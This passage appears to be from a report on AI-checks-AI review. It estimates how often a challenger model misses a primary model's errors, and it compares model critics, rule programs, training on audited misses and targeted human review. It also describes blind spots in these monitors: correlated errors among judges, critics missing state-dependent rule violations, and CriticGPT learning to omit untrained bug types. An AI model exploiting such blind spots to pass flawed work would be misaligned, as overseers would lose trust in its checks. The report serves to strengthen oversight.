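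GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer, finding 64 errors on its own, so its ability may account for much of the gain. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as one by each model, and the difference could be due to chance. Being unrelated to Claude did not make up for Gemini 2.5 Flash's low ability. Flash found 20% of the errors per review, fewer than the 27% that Claude found in a new session. The study doesn't report how many of the errors Flash found would have been new.

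A weaker model may still be valuable in a panel of strong ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.56 among accurate frontier judges. These judges made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, even when they came from different developers. Of the combinations it tested, a mix of frontier and open-weight judges had the highest effective number of votes and the most accurate majority vote.

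### Rules and tests

A program that adds up a column of figures shares no training data with either model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues more broadly for such checks in software. A reviewer without a specification can compare code only with itself, so it can't tell when the code is consistently wrong. A specification or a set of tests gives it something outside the code to compare with.

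In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained small AI agents on simulated service tasks, penalising each broken rule, such as acting before checking a precondition. Either a program or a critic, which was a copy of the agent's own model, decided when to apply the penalty. Agents trained with the program broke 0.38 rules per task on average, and those trained with the critic broke 0.94.

But the critic in that comparison had no blind spot, since it detected every violation. Li and Shi blame its failure on the roughly 6% of its flags that were wrong. The program's results also come from only three runs. Its average task success was 33% with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would produce.

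In a separate test of detection, the critic noticed violations that were obvious from the text but almost never noticed ones that required keeping track of earlier steps, such as overwriting a file the agent had never read. Neither giving it the rules nor using a larger critic helped. A program can detect this kind of overwrite by searching the log.

Programs do badly when the error concerns what the user wanted. On simulated airline requests, Li and Shi studied failures in which the agent had followed every procedure. The critic predicted these failures with an F1 score of 0.63, compared with 0.23 for a set of rules. LeVine and colleagues replaced their model checker with a program that checked only the form of each tool call. With four OpenAI models as the primary, the program raised success from about 65% to 72%, while the model checker raised it to 85%.

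Rules therefore work best alongside a challenger. Most of the work is writing and updating them, and a wrong rule can reject every correct output it applies to. Before using a rule, a tester should run it on archived misses and on correct outputs. If it catches 5 of the 24 missed errors in the audit example and rejects no correct outputs, the estimated miss rate falls from 31% to about 24%. Because whoever wrote the rule had already seen those 24 errors, only misses from later audits can confirm the improvement.

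### Training on audited misses

Training a challenger on the errors it missed gives it the examples that its own verdicts leave out. There is little direct evidence that this works. Moya and colleagues had great success training on audited errors, but they trained the primary model rather than a challenger. CriticGPT became much better at finding the kinds of bug that its trainers inserted, but it also learned to leave out other kinds.

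A related approach trains a second model to judge the challenger's objections. *CIVER* (2026) scores each criticism of a piece of code by how it responds to a repair of the alleged fault and to an unrelated change. It distinguished faulty code from the repaired version in 77% of pairs. The model that writes the criticisms stays fixed, so this approach is more likely to remove false alarms than to reveal errors that model never mentioned.

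Finding enough misses to train on takes a lot of labour. At the audit example's 2% rate, graders would have to read about 25,000 passed outputs to collect 500 missed errors, and some of those must stay out of training to test the result. Targeted audits find misses faster but may overlook the ones both models share. The training set also needs correct outputs that resemble the missed errors, or the challenger may learn to flag everything of that type. If training has worked, the challenger will miss fewer of the reserved errors without flagging more of the correct outputs.

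### More human review of one kind of output

People can review a whole category of outputs if they can recognise it before they know which outputs are wrong. This works for "contracts over 50 pages" but not for "unsupported claims". Suppose long contracts make up 10% of the passed outputs in the audit example and contain 60% of the escaped errors. Reviewers would read 9,400 outputs, of which about 1,130, or one in eight, are wrong, compared with one in 50 among all passed outputs.

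If the reviewers catch 80% of these errors, escaped errors fall from 1.9% of all outputs to 1.0%. If they only match the experts in *EduPanel*, who caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct work, escaped errors fall to 1.4% and the reviewers also raise over 800 false alarms. Several reviewers per output do somewhat better. In the study of policy violations, a majority vote of three people scored about 3 points higher on F1 than one person, but took three times the labour.

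If people review only the cases where the models disagree, the errors the models share go uncorrected. In Scarinci and colleagues' study, experts reviewed the 1,416 labels that the panel disputed, but the study's audit implies that about 270 wrong labels remained among the 11,310 that the panel had accepted. A random audit after human review, graded by people who didn't do the reviewing, shows how many errors remain.

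### When a pass stops being evidence

How much a pass tells you depends on both of the challenger's error rates:

chance that a passed output is wrong = q × β ÷ (q × β + (1 − q) × (1 − false-alarm rate))

In the audit example, 6.1% of all outputs are wrong, compared with 2.0% of those the challenger passes, so a pass cuts the risk of error by about two-thirds. If the challenger misses 80% of the errors on some kind of output, with the same error rate and false-alarm rate, a pass cuts the risk only from 6.1% to 5.0%. At a miss rate of 98%, a pass would not reduce the risk.

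Where the two models miss the same errors, the organisation should treat a pass from the challenger as if no check had taken place. If it would not release the primary's work unchecked, it needs a person, a test or a source document to confirm each output, or it should stop using the primary for that work. The same applies after an update that changes the primary's errors, until a new audit has measured what the challenger misses. It also applies wherever nobody can establish ground truth, because nobody can then know how reliable a pass is.

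The flags are still worth reading, because even with a miss rate of 80%, about two in five flags in this example would point to a real error.
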